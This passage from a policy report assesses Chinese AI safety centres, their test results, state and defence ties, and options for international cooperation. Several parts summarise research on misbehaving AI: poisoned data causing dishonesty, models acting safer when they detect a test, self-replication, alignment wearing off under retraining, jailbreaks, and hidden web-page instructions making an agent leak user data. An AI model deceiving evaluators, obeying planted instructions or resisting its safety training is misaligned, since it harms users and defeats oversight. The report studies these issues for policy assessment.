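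- Can other people repeat the test? They need the names of the models, the questions and the settings. A centre may have good reason to withhold questions about weapons, but it can still name the models and describe its method.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025, then published two rounds of test results under its own name. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the dangers into misuse by outsiders, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one model. For each danger, evaluators ask where the model will operate, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. For a cyberattack, the answers might be an environment with internet access, a criminal gang, and skill at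 finding software flaws.

The framework also sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks that the laboratory considers intolerable. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas and found no model over a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication. The exceptions were some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These results depend partly on where the laboratory drew its lines, so a foreign institute would want to see the underlying scores.

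*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, updated five of the seven areas in February 2026. They tested 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, and listed the exact versions, which makes the work easier to repeat. The text introducing the models mistakenly mentions Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which appears in the table of models. A reader who skipped the table would think that the new results covered DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

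To measure how much a model could help a human attacker, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Grading is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors.

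The laboratory uses a harder test, PACEbench, to see whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone. The benchmark, built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, simulates networks with several machines, uncertain targets and working defences. According to AI Safety in China, the seven frontier models in the original study completed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex networks and never got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The February 2026 update added 17 complex scenarios, bringing the total to 32 environments.

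The update tested manipulation by having AI models try to change other models' opinions. Recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier generations. A training method meant to make models more resistant reduced the shift in opinion by 62.36% in the best case, without harming their general abilities. However, a chatbot that changes its answer after an argument may be a poor stand-in for a voter or a fraud victim.

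The new deception experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a little bad training data on one subject makes a model dishonest about others. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to cause this, and that reducing the share of bad samples improved honesty only marginally. They also found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against bad habits in agents that save their own memories and tools. It is a good sign that the laboratory reports remedies that barely worked, since a partner institute would otherwise waste time on them.

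The results are dated, because testing ended on January 31, 2026, and the Z.AI model tested was GLM-4.7. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing institute, assessed the company's later GLM-5.2 and found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model released in February 2026. The Shanghai report is therefore no longer good evidence that models cannot manage long attacks. Its biological and chemical results are older still, because the February update did not change them from July 2025.

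Other researchers can repeat at least part of this work because the laboratory offers a toolkit, DeepSafe, which has more than 25 datasets and includes benchmarks from the laboratory's own risk evaluations. Foreign readers may still come across SALAD-Bench, a 2024 safety benchmark that IAPS listed among the laboratory's most relevant work. It is now mainly of historical interest, and DeepSafe and the 2026 report are better starting points for comparing methods.

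Older Chinese benchmarks often stop being updated. Jeffrey Ding checked three of them in 2025 for *Abandoned?*, in his ChinAI newsletter, and found that only CAICT's had regular updates. The public page for Flames, a test of values built by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word, because developers can run some of these tests themselves. But before a foreign institute builds on a Chinese benchmark, it should check when the benchmark was last updated and who would fix a faulty question.

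### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows many models over time, which a single paper cannot do. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, describes two kinds of benchmark. Capability benchmarks measure whether a model can do something dangerous, while safety benchmarks measure whether it refuses harmful requests, resists tricks and answers honestly.

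Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, and a risk index combines them. Suppose two models know equally well how to fix a failed biology experiment, but one refuses nine in ten harmful requests and the other only two in ten. Their capability scores would be similar and their safety scores far apart, so the second model would look riskier. The summary does not give the formula for the index, so an assessor should look for it in the full report before reading much into small differences in the index.

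Concordia also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. In the year up to the first report, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

The benchmarks behind those figures measure quite different things. In the same year, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge about cyberattacks, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws. On CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that the Shanghai laboratory also uses, the top score rose only from 25 to 40. The knowledge test alone would have made the models look much closer to being competent hackers.

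Some of the biology tests include a human baseline, which makes the results easier to interpret. Four models did better than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model scored 71.5, compared with 79 for people. Safeguards had not kept up, since on one set of harmful biology questions only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%.

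The loss-of-control results are harder to interpret. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early-warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. These scores are worrying in themselves, but a chatbot that gives false answers under pressure may be neither able nor inclined to escape human control. The 50% rise therefore deserves less confidence than the cyberattack figures.

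The monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on May 29, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. Version 2.0 followed in July, adding manipulation to the first report's four areas. In August Concordia announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

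A severalfold rise is much bigger than any in the first report. More capable models could explain it, but new tests or a new formula could also raise the index. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to find models that Concordia scored under both versions and see how far their scores moved. Until then, it is safer to use version 2.0 to compare models than to extend the 2025 trend.

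Concordia also works with some of the organisations whose research or models an assessor might rely on it to judge. It wrote the 2025 framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two of its staff contributed to a Peking University paper on AI deception. Five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI, a company whose models one would expect a risk monitor to cover, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Such ties are normal in a small field, but as with Concordia's list of research groups, a second opinion is wise, especially on Z.AI's models.

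### Why alignment training wears off

Peking University's best work for this purpose, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), examines why further training so easily undoes the good behaviour a model has learned. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then on a far smaller set of examples of good behaviour.

The researchers treat the model as a tool for compressing data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space, so the compression rate for each dataset measures how much of it the model has retained. When further training disturbs the model, this rate changes in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, so the rate for a dataset one-tenth the size would change about ten times as much. The rate for the small alignment dataset therefore changes most, and the model drifts back towards what it learned in pre-training.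 The researchers call this elasticity, and in their experiments it grew stronger with larger models and more pre-training data.

If they are right, the problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and it would get worse as those models grow. But the paper's conclusion that language models "inherently" resist alignment goes further than its evidence. The theory rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers call its main weakness. Because of the cost, they also did not check the effect systematically throughout pre-training and alignment, and they left models that handle images for later. An institute with more computing power could run those checks without either side having to share dangerous material.

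### CAICT's tests of 15 models

CAICT's main published safety test covered 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and put one in its safest category, "controllable". It released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November.

The testers asked models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

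These are serious findings about a well-defined harm, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them about its own country's companies. However, most of the results are anonymous, as ChinAI points out, and this makes them less useful. The models are open, so any institute could download them and check the scores if it knew which score belonged to which model. CAICT also tested no foreign models in this round, so its figures don't show whether 32.7% is unusually bad or typical of coding models everywhere.

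CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but gave no baseline. The rise could have been from 1% of answers to 3%, or from 20% to 60%. By contrast, when Peking University researchers found that a short, ordinary prompt could trap DeepSeek's R1 in endless reasoning, they named the model, so anyone could check the result.

CAICT may have to keep its results anonymous because it depends on companies volunteering for its tests, and fewer might volunteer if a bad score became public. A foreign partner could ask for the names in confidence, or ask CAICT to run the same questions on a few foreign models for comparison.

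CAICT is open about the field's problems. In its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, it complains that safety benchmarks lack consensus and that results from different institutions are hard to compare because methods, datasets and measures all differ. It also reports that language models invented facts in more than 10% of outputs, and models that handle images did so in more than 30%. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* shows that the language-model figure comes from a separate test that also involved 15 models, so the two tests are easy to confuse.

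### Newer benchmarks, and models that notice a test

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 large models on a wide range of risks, including autonomous agents, scientific uses of AI, robots and catastrophic harm. They found widespread weaknesses and released the benchmark publicly. The author list also helps clarify how Zeng Yi's many posts are related, since 17 of the 21 authors list all three of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment and the BrainCog laboratory as affiliations. The three bodies evidently share many researchers, so if two of them report the same result, an assessor should not count it as independent confirmation.

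At CnAISDA's closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. The Institute for AI International Governance named the model in its official account of the meeting but did not give its criteria. In other fields, a maturity model grades how well established an organisation's working practices are, often on a scale of several levels. If this one follows the pattern, it would assess AI developers rather than their models. A visiting institute could usefully ask the laboratory for the criteria and one worked example. At the same meeting, Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. He also called for open methods and reproducible evaluations, so a visiting institute could politely ask for Tsinghua's code.

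Fudan's two best-known studies report that some AI systems can copy themselves and that some models behave more safely when they recognise a test. The usual objection to self-copying results is that success in a test may not carry over to the real world. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score on AISI's own benchmark would not prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to without being asked.

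The finding about test behaviour has support from outside China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that some models can tell an evaluation from normal use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This affects every safety score described above, because if a model behaves more safely during a test, its refusal rate in ordinary use will be lower than Concordia or CAICT measured.

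### Similar to foreign work, or thinner?

Observers commonly find that Chinese safety research closely parallels work elsewhere. DigiChina found that several CnAISDA members were already doing work closely aligned with the core functions of foreign AI safety institutes, including technical research and evaluations. The Shanghai and Concordia results support this, since both draw on benchmarks that foreign researchers know and cover American models as well as Chinese ones.

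The other assessment is that the Chinese work covers some risks in less depth and is less open about results. CAICT itself has observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Its long safety report of November 2025 did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia's analysts because CAICT's president had spoken about their importance.

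The answer depends on the centre, as the coverage of three sets of tests shows:

| Risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia's monitor | CAICT's coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, updated in February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Yes, but results date from July 2025 | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Yes, updated in February 2026 | Yes, added after the first report | No |
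| Deception or loss of control | Yes, updated in February 2026 | Yes, partly through honesty tests | No |
| Faulty or invented output | No | No | Yes |

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia do testing close to that of a foreign institute, while CAICT's coding tests cover much less. But CAICT tests for more than it appears to from abroad. Its first benchmark, in 2024, included questions about whether models sought power. Ding wrote in 2025 that the scope had since shrunk, but later said he was wrong because he had missed the coding tests. CAICT's plans for 2026 included tests of AI agents and of how independently AI can write code.

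The complaint about openness applies most to CAICT and least to the centres that release their benchmarks. Its force also depends on what a centre withholds. The Network's own members withhold test questions on weapons and cyberattacks, so a Chinese centre that did the same would be following good practice, but a centre that hides which company's model failed is protecting the company rather than the public.

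The political side of *anquan* can also distort scores. A model could get a better "safety" score by censoring more if a standard treats departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, as *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the human rights group HRIC, describes. CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group, for instance, reported that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content security risk. An assessor would need the list of categories before treating that figure as a safety result. Capture-the-flag tests and questions about laboratory protocols do not have this problem, so they are a better basis for comparison.

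Work that parallels foreign research is still useful because an independent team can catch errors. Chinese researchers can also find problems that few foreign institutes would think to look for. For example, CAICT cites a Tsinghua study which found that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was polluted. Junk in a model's vocabulary, the set of text fragments it reads and writes, suggests junk in its training data.

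### Good research and weak safeguards

None of this shows that Chinese commercial models are safe, and much of the best evidence that they are not comes from the Chinese centres. In Concordia's first report, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. CAICT found similar weaknesses in the coding models. A foreign institute that refused to work with a university group because DeepSeek's safeguards were poor would lose access to people who study the problem.

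The evidence on companies is also mixed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer a Future of Life Institute survey on safety in 2026, but neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). By January 2026, 22 Chinese companies had signed the safety commitments that CAICT organised, up from 17 originally. But AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in 2025. More recently, AI Safety in China has reported on a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and on Kimi's steps to curb cyber offence.

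CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. More capable models need stronger safeguards, but open weights make safeguards harder to keep in place because users can retrain the model. The Peking research suggests that retraining erodes good behaviour first.

Research is less separate from products at laboratories that build their own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, but none of the 13 tested in its February 2026 report was its own. Before agreeing to a joint project, a foreign institute could ask the laboratory to run the same tests on its own latest model and share the results.

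## Establishing whom a centre answers to

Before a foreign institute shares data with a Chinese research group, it needs to know who could stop the project, see the data or change the conclusions. Few Chinese centres are entirely part of the government or independent of it. Public universities, state-funded laboratories and even professional societies have ties to the state, and the strength of those ties varies so much that "non-governmental" is a matter of degree.

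Under China's Higher Education Law, the president of a public university runs it under the leadership of its Communist Party committee, which also decides who heads its departments and institutes. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals. This doesn't necessarily mean that a Party official reviews each AI paper before publication. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that, faced with powerful AI, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". But Yao is a Turing Award winner whom Xi has praised in a public letter, so his freedom to say this is weak evidence that a junior researcher could do the same.

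A state-funded laboratory is usually closer to the government than a university group is, because officials can shut the laboratory down. A think tank inside a ministry, such as CAICT, is even closer.

Professional societies can also act together on national questions. In late March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and several societies announced boycotts of a leading AI conference that had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. In April, 16 of the association's affiliated societies issued a joint statement against "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The societies had their own reason to object, since the conference had excluded fellow scholars. But a multinational body that turns away one Chinese centre may find that others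 withdraw too.

### Six checks, in order

The first checks rely mostly on public records, and the last needs answers from the centre itself.

1. Find out what the centre is in law. It may be a public institution, a company, a registered non-profit or simply part of a university. A hub inside Tsinghua would normally need the university to sign for it, and the university's obligations would then apply to the project.
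2. Trace the money. Papers name the grants that paid for particular projects, but it matters more who pays the salaries and the rent. A funder that could close the centre has influence even if it never interferes.
3. Ask who appoints the director and who can remove them. If a city government chose the head of a nominally private institute, it has more control than the registration suggests.
4. List the official posts that the senior researchers hold, and ask in which capacity each would take part.
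5. Look for defence links, both in the institution and in the team that would do the work.
6. Test the freedom to publish. Look for past results that embarrassed the centre's funder or a Chinese company. Then propose a contract under which either side may publish the agreed results after a short period for comment. If the centre can't accept that, ask whose consent it needs.

Official posts need the most judgement because the best-known people in this field hold several. Xue Lan leads I-AIIG, the Tsinghua policy institute, and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published AI ethics norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) reported that he had attended, as an adviser, its AI committee's meeting on a planned report about frontier AI risk. Zeng Yi chaired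 the meeting.

A researcher who only advises a government can pass ideas to officials, but can't commit the state to anything and need not take instructions from it. A researcher who sits on a committee that writes rules has more power and more reason to keep officials happy. A salaried official represents the state, even if the invitation describes them differently.

### From rival bids to a coalition

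It is harder to establish whom CnAISDA answers to than it is for any single centre. The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute was raised publicly at a BAAI conference in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and Zhang Yaqin called for one the next month. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and both wanted the national role. Zeng's Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the UK institute for a meeting that October.

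Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose one contender. CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit attended by more than 150 people. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said CnAISDA's purpose was to help carry out the Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. He also said it would represent "the Chinese side" in work with the foreign institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance.

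Its eight founders are:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- four research institutes: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

DigiChina noticed that the local Beijing and Shanghai bodies were missing, though Zeng is among the experts on CnAISDA's website. CCID's inclusion was a surprise because it had played little part in international AI policy. It mainly does research for the government and supports industry associations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might provide administrative support or represent industrial development interests. CCID also has a military-industry arm, which offers testing services and helps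 turn joint military and civilian innovations into products.

Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and so are Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. Fu, a retired diplomat, announced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in a newspaper article. At the launch, CnAISDA circulated six proposals, including keeping the United Nations as the main place for governments to consult while the safety institutes shared good practice. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten humanity and an international group of experts to assess risks.

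### Government backing, activity and limits

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first official to confirm this in public was Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. He spoke in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo's role at the NDRC fits that guess, but he didn't say which department had given the support or whether it could give CnAISDA orders.

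CnAISDA organised the three-hour plenary where Huo spoke, the first at the conference to focus on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took part. CnAISDA also presented a new version of the voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, which included a promise to join international discussions on AI safety.

A year later, CnAISDA's event at the same conference was a closed-door evening meeting of just over 70 people. Attendees included members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. One topic was the role that AI safety institutes should play. The smaller format could mean that CnAISDA had lost standing since 2025, or that it had moved from speeches to working discussions. On the same day, I-AIIG drew more than 300 people to a separate forum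 held with a United Nations University hub, according to its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. The UK institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. According to AI Frontiers, many observers took the Party leadership's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system as a hint that a Chinese institute would test frontier models at home. After the Paris launch, Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* predicted instead that CnAISDA would mainly represent China in talks and was unlikely to test models in the short term. After the July 2026 meeting, its organisers said that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but announced no staff or money for this.

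No other Chinese body has clearly filled the gap. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found that Beijing still lacked an evaluator of frontier AI risk with clear powers. It listed CnAISDA, five ministries, the internet regulator, the NDRC and the army as bodies with a stake in the subject.

AI Frontiers compares CnAISDA's structure with those of the Canadian and French institutes, which also draw on existing organisations. France created no new legal body for its institute, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and two other public bodies. The Canadian institute works with the National Research Council and with CIFAR, a research charity. Canada and France both belong to the Network, so CnAISDA's coalition structure can't by itself explain why it is outside the Network.

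The more important difference is that foreign partners know who is responsible for the Canadian and French institutes. Canada's federal industry department houses its institute and has C$50 million for it over five years. In France, an office in the economy ministry and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, jointly steer the institute. A foreign partner with a complaint about CnAISDA could contact Tsinghua, but wouldn't know which part of the government to approach. The French case also shows that the Network's members accept some ties to security agencies in each other's institutes, so if they object to such ties in a Chinese centre, their concern is with the Chinese state rather than with security agencies in general.

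### A worked example: the TC260 working group

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a good test of the fourth check. On March 20, 2026, the standards committee TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, WG9, with Zhou in the chair. A broader group for new technologies, which also covered quantum computing, had previously done most of this work. According to AI Safety in China, WG9 has four vice-chairs:

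- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, the national team that responds to cybersecurity emergencies
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

The appointment shows that the authorities trust Zhou with national standards and that he deals regularly with the police ministry and security testers. It probably also helps his laboratory's methods get into official rules. In April, TC260 listed the assessment of "AI security capability maturity" among its priorities for the year. In July, a researcher from the laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model at CnAISDA's meeting. The two may not be the same project, but the overlap suggests that the laboratory's ideas are similar to the committee's plans.

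Zhou chairs a committee that includes a police employee. This doesn't make his laboratory part of the police, or show that the police direct its research or see its data. Standards committees in many countries bring together officials, companies and scientists. Much of WG9's agenda, such as agent safety and the protection of personal data, is also familiar from abroad, as is some of the agencies' own work. In March, for example, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could cause OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to leak its user's data.

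The appointment also doesn't show who funds the laboratory or whether it can publish freely, so these must be checked separately. A foreign partner should ask whether anyone on the joint project also works for WG9, and whether the laboratory would have to hand over unpublished results if a member agency asked for them. The partner should also look up which part of the government runs the evaluation centre that employs Hou, because this isn't clear from the centre's name.

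A partner might even see the appointment as an advantage, because at WG9's first meeting Zhou called for stronger international cooperation, including ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

### Tracing defence ties

Analysts usually start with a public tracker. The best known is the China Defence Universities Tracker, first published in 2019 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. It describes universities' defence laboratories, military research and security credentials, and rates each university's risk. Analysts then check government lists, such as the US Entity List, which names BAAI, and Canada's list of foreign research organisations connected to military or state-security bodies. They also pay attention to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with a long history of military research. One of them, Beihang,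 is a partner in BAAI's FlagSafe platform.

These sources describe institutions, so learning about people requires a search of their co-authors. The searcher looks up each proposed team member's papers from the past five years or so and notes every co-author from a military academy or defence company. Searching in Chinese as well as English finds more papers. Many Chinese researchers share a name, so each match needs confirming by e-mail address, department or subject. The searcher then reads the papers, because a joint study of missile guidance matters much more than a paper on chatbot bias with a former student who now teaches at a military university.

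All these methods can make a centre look more military than it is. A university's rating covers thousands of people who have never done defence work. One can infer little about a tool that Peking University built from Beihang's place in FlagSafe, and nothing about Yao's research from CCID's military arm, although CCID and Yao both belong to CnAISDA. Shared events are even weaker evidence. In May 2026 Tsinghua's CISS held a seminar on AI risk with experts from the army's National Defense University, Beijing Normal University and CAICT, among others (Center for International Security and Strategy, *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar*, 2026). Its subject was possible cooperation with the United States, and people who want to prevent an AI crisis between two armed forces have good reason to invite military scholars.

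The same methods can miss real ties. Secret work doesn't produce public papers, and a tracker may have no entry for a centre that opened recently or is outside any university. Elmgren and Guest say that Peng Cheng Laboratory, despite its civilian-sounding name, has close links to the Chinese military as a main "cyber range", a place to practise cyberattack and defence. Its director, Gao Wen, has written about the risks of advanced AI, but they thought the laboratory's military links could make him an awkward partner for foreigners.

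A match on a list should therefore prompt a closer look at the team, and enquiries should continue even if there is no match. The record should show whether each tie belongs to a person, a department or the whole institution, and how old it is. A listing can have practical effects even when contact is legal. According to AI Frontiers, the Entity List doesn't forbid non-commercial contact with BAAI, but BAAI's listing is likely to discourage it because it is unclear how the limits apply to technical work on AI.

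### CnAISDA or a single centre?

A multinational body that wants Chinese participation could approach CnAISDA, or it could go straight to one laboratory or university group.

Elmgren and Guest argued for a single official counterpart in November 2024, before CnAISDA existed. Without one, foreigners have to guess which Chinese institutions matter, and may spend years dealing with an institution that has no influence. An official counterpart also has a mandate to coordinate the other institutions and would presumably have a settled way of consulting senior officials, so decisions could come faster. CnAISDA's experts do have access to senior officials. Singer and colleagues thought the group might already be influencing Xi, and pointed to a Politburo study session in April 2025 that called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

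The objection is that CnAISDA speaks for the state in practice. Its organisers repeated in July 2026 that it was "representing China", and an official has confirmed the government's support. If a multinational body gave it a seat and described this as participation without the government, other members could fairly complain. CnAISDA is not a ministry, and some of its leaders have warned of extreme AI risks for years. That is a good reason to invite Yao or Xue by name, but inviting CnAISDA itself would mean inviting China's chosen representative.

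CnAISDA's access may also be less unusual than it looks. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo at that April session, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which did not help found CnAISDA.

Working with a single centre gives a foreign partner more control over the subject and the people involved. Scientists can agree on a test, run it and publish the results without first settling who speaks for China. Elmgren and Guest thought CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could offer many of the benefits of an official institute on narrow topics, such as measuring whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CnAISDA's members also work with foreigners separately from the coalition. Singapore has tested models for weaknesses with BAAI, and Tsinghua experts signed the London declaration of the IDAIS scientists' dialogues in 2026.

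A good study from a small university group may never reach anyone who makes decisions. That risk is much smaller for Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs the group that drafts national standards. The most influential centres are generally also the closest to the state, so a foreign body will rarely find one that is both very influential and very independent. A technical result can still be useful without a minister's attention, because developers and other testers can apply it directly.

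A body whose rules exclude the Chinese government would do better to start with a single centre than with CnAISDA, which it should treat as a state representative when applying those rules. It can still tell CnAISDA about the project so that nobody in Beijing thinks foreigners are hiding it. Mutual recognition of test results would need the agreement of the Chinese government itself, because a laboratory can't promise that Chinese regulators will accept a foreign test and CnAISDA has no known power to make that promise.

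## Choosing a form of participation

A multinational body that has chosen a Chinese centre still has to decide what form of participation to offer it. A laboratory with a standing seat learns far more about the body's methods than a professor who comments on one draft, and taking the seat away is much harder than no longer inviting the professor. The table lists five forms in order of increasing commitment. Chinese researchers already take part in the first three ways. The Network has announced no observer seats for institutions, so the observer-seat row describes a proposal. In the last row, the foreign body deals with CnAISDA as its counterpart instead of inviting a single centre.

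| Form | What the seat gives | Who must consent | Who pays | What it commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a personal capacity | Drafts and a voice, rarely any test data; a say in the final text only for full members of a panel | The expert and the organisers; often the employer; a government if it does the nominating | Sponsors pay for the secretariat; the expert may work unpaid | The expert's time and name, but not the employer's |
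| Member of a scholars' network | Meetings, contacts and a voice in joint statements; no data unless members arrange it | The scholar and the organisers | Sponsors and host institutions | Little beyond a name on a statement |
| Partner in one project | The documents and data that the project needs; a say in its methods, but no vote elsewhere | Both institutions, and anyone whose data or models they use | Usually each side for its own staff, unless a grant covers both | Staff and computing power until an agreed date |
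| Institutional observer (proposed) | Selected documents and a voice in some working groups; no vote | The body's members, and whoever can sign for the centre | Not settled for the Network | Regular attendance and expert help |
| CnAISDA as counterpart | Whatever the two sides negotiate; no vote unless the body grants one | The body's members, CnAISDA and, in practice, the Chinese government | Not settled | Continuing relations with China's chosen representative |

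### Experts in a personal capacity

Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. China chose Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation, according to the UK government's July 2025 notice *International AI Safety Report*, and he is also on the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. Although Zeng is an academic, a body whose rules exclude the Chinese government should count a seat like his as state participation, because the government filled it.

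Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin have the other kind of seat, as senior advisers, a group of leading researchers separate from the national nominees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the latest edition, sent early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to the panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. They considered the comments but decided for themselves what to change. An adviser can therefore suggest corrections before publication but has no vote, and gets no private test data because the Report only reviews existing research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, so the country that coordinates the Network already helps run a project that includes Chinese scientists.

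None of the 18 companies that reviewed the Report's 2026 edition is Chinese. The July 2025 list included a US nominee, a lawyer from the Commerce Department, but the United States is not among the 29 countries that the 2026 edition names. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the Report's arrangements, which now include a nominee from China but none from the United States.

Membership of the UN's scientific panel is closer to being purely personal. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve for three years and may not deal with military AI. The terms also allow no more than two members from the same country or institution and require candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. According to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, people applied for themselves, though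 the selectors also considered governments' nominations, and the work is unpaid. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

Song Haitao and Wang Jian hold the panel's two Chinese seats, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is easy to confuse with Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wang is an expert in cloud computing, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Neither leads a centre on the earlier working list. China already has its maximum of two members, so a third Chinese scientist can't join before the terms end in February 2029 unless Song or Wang leaves. But the panel may consult outside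 experts informally, and a centre could offer useful test results that way.

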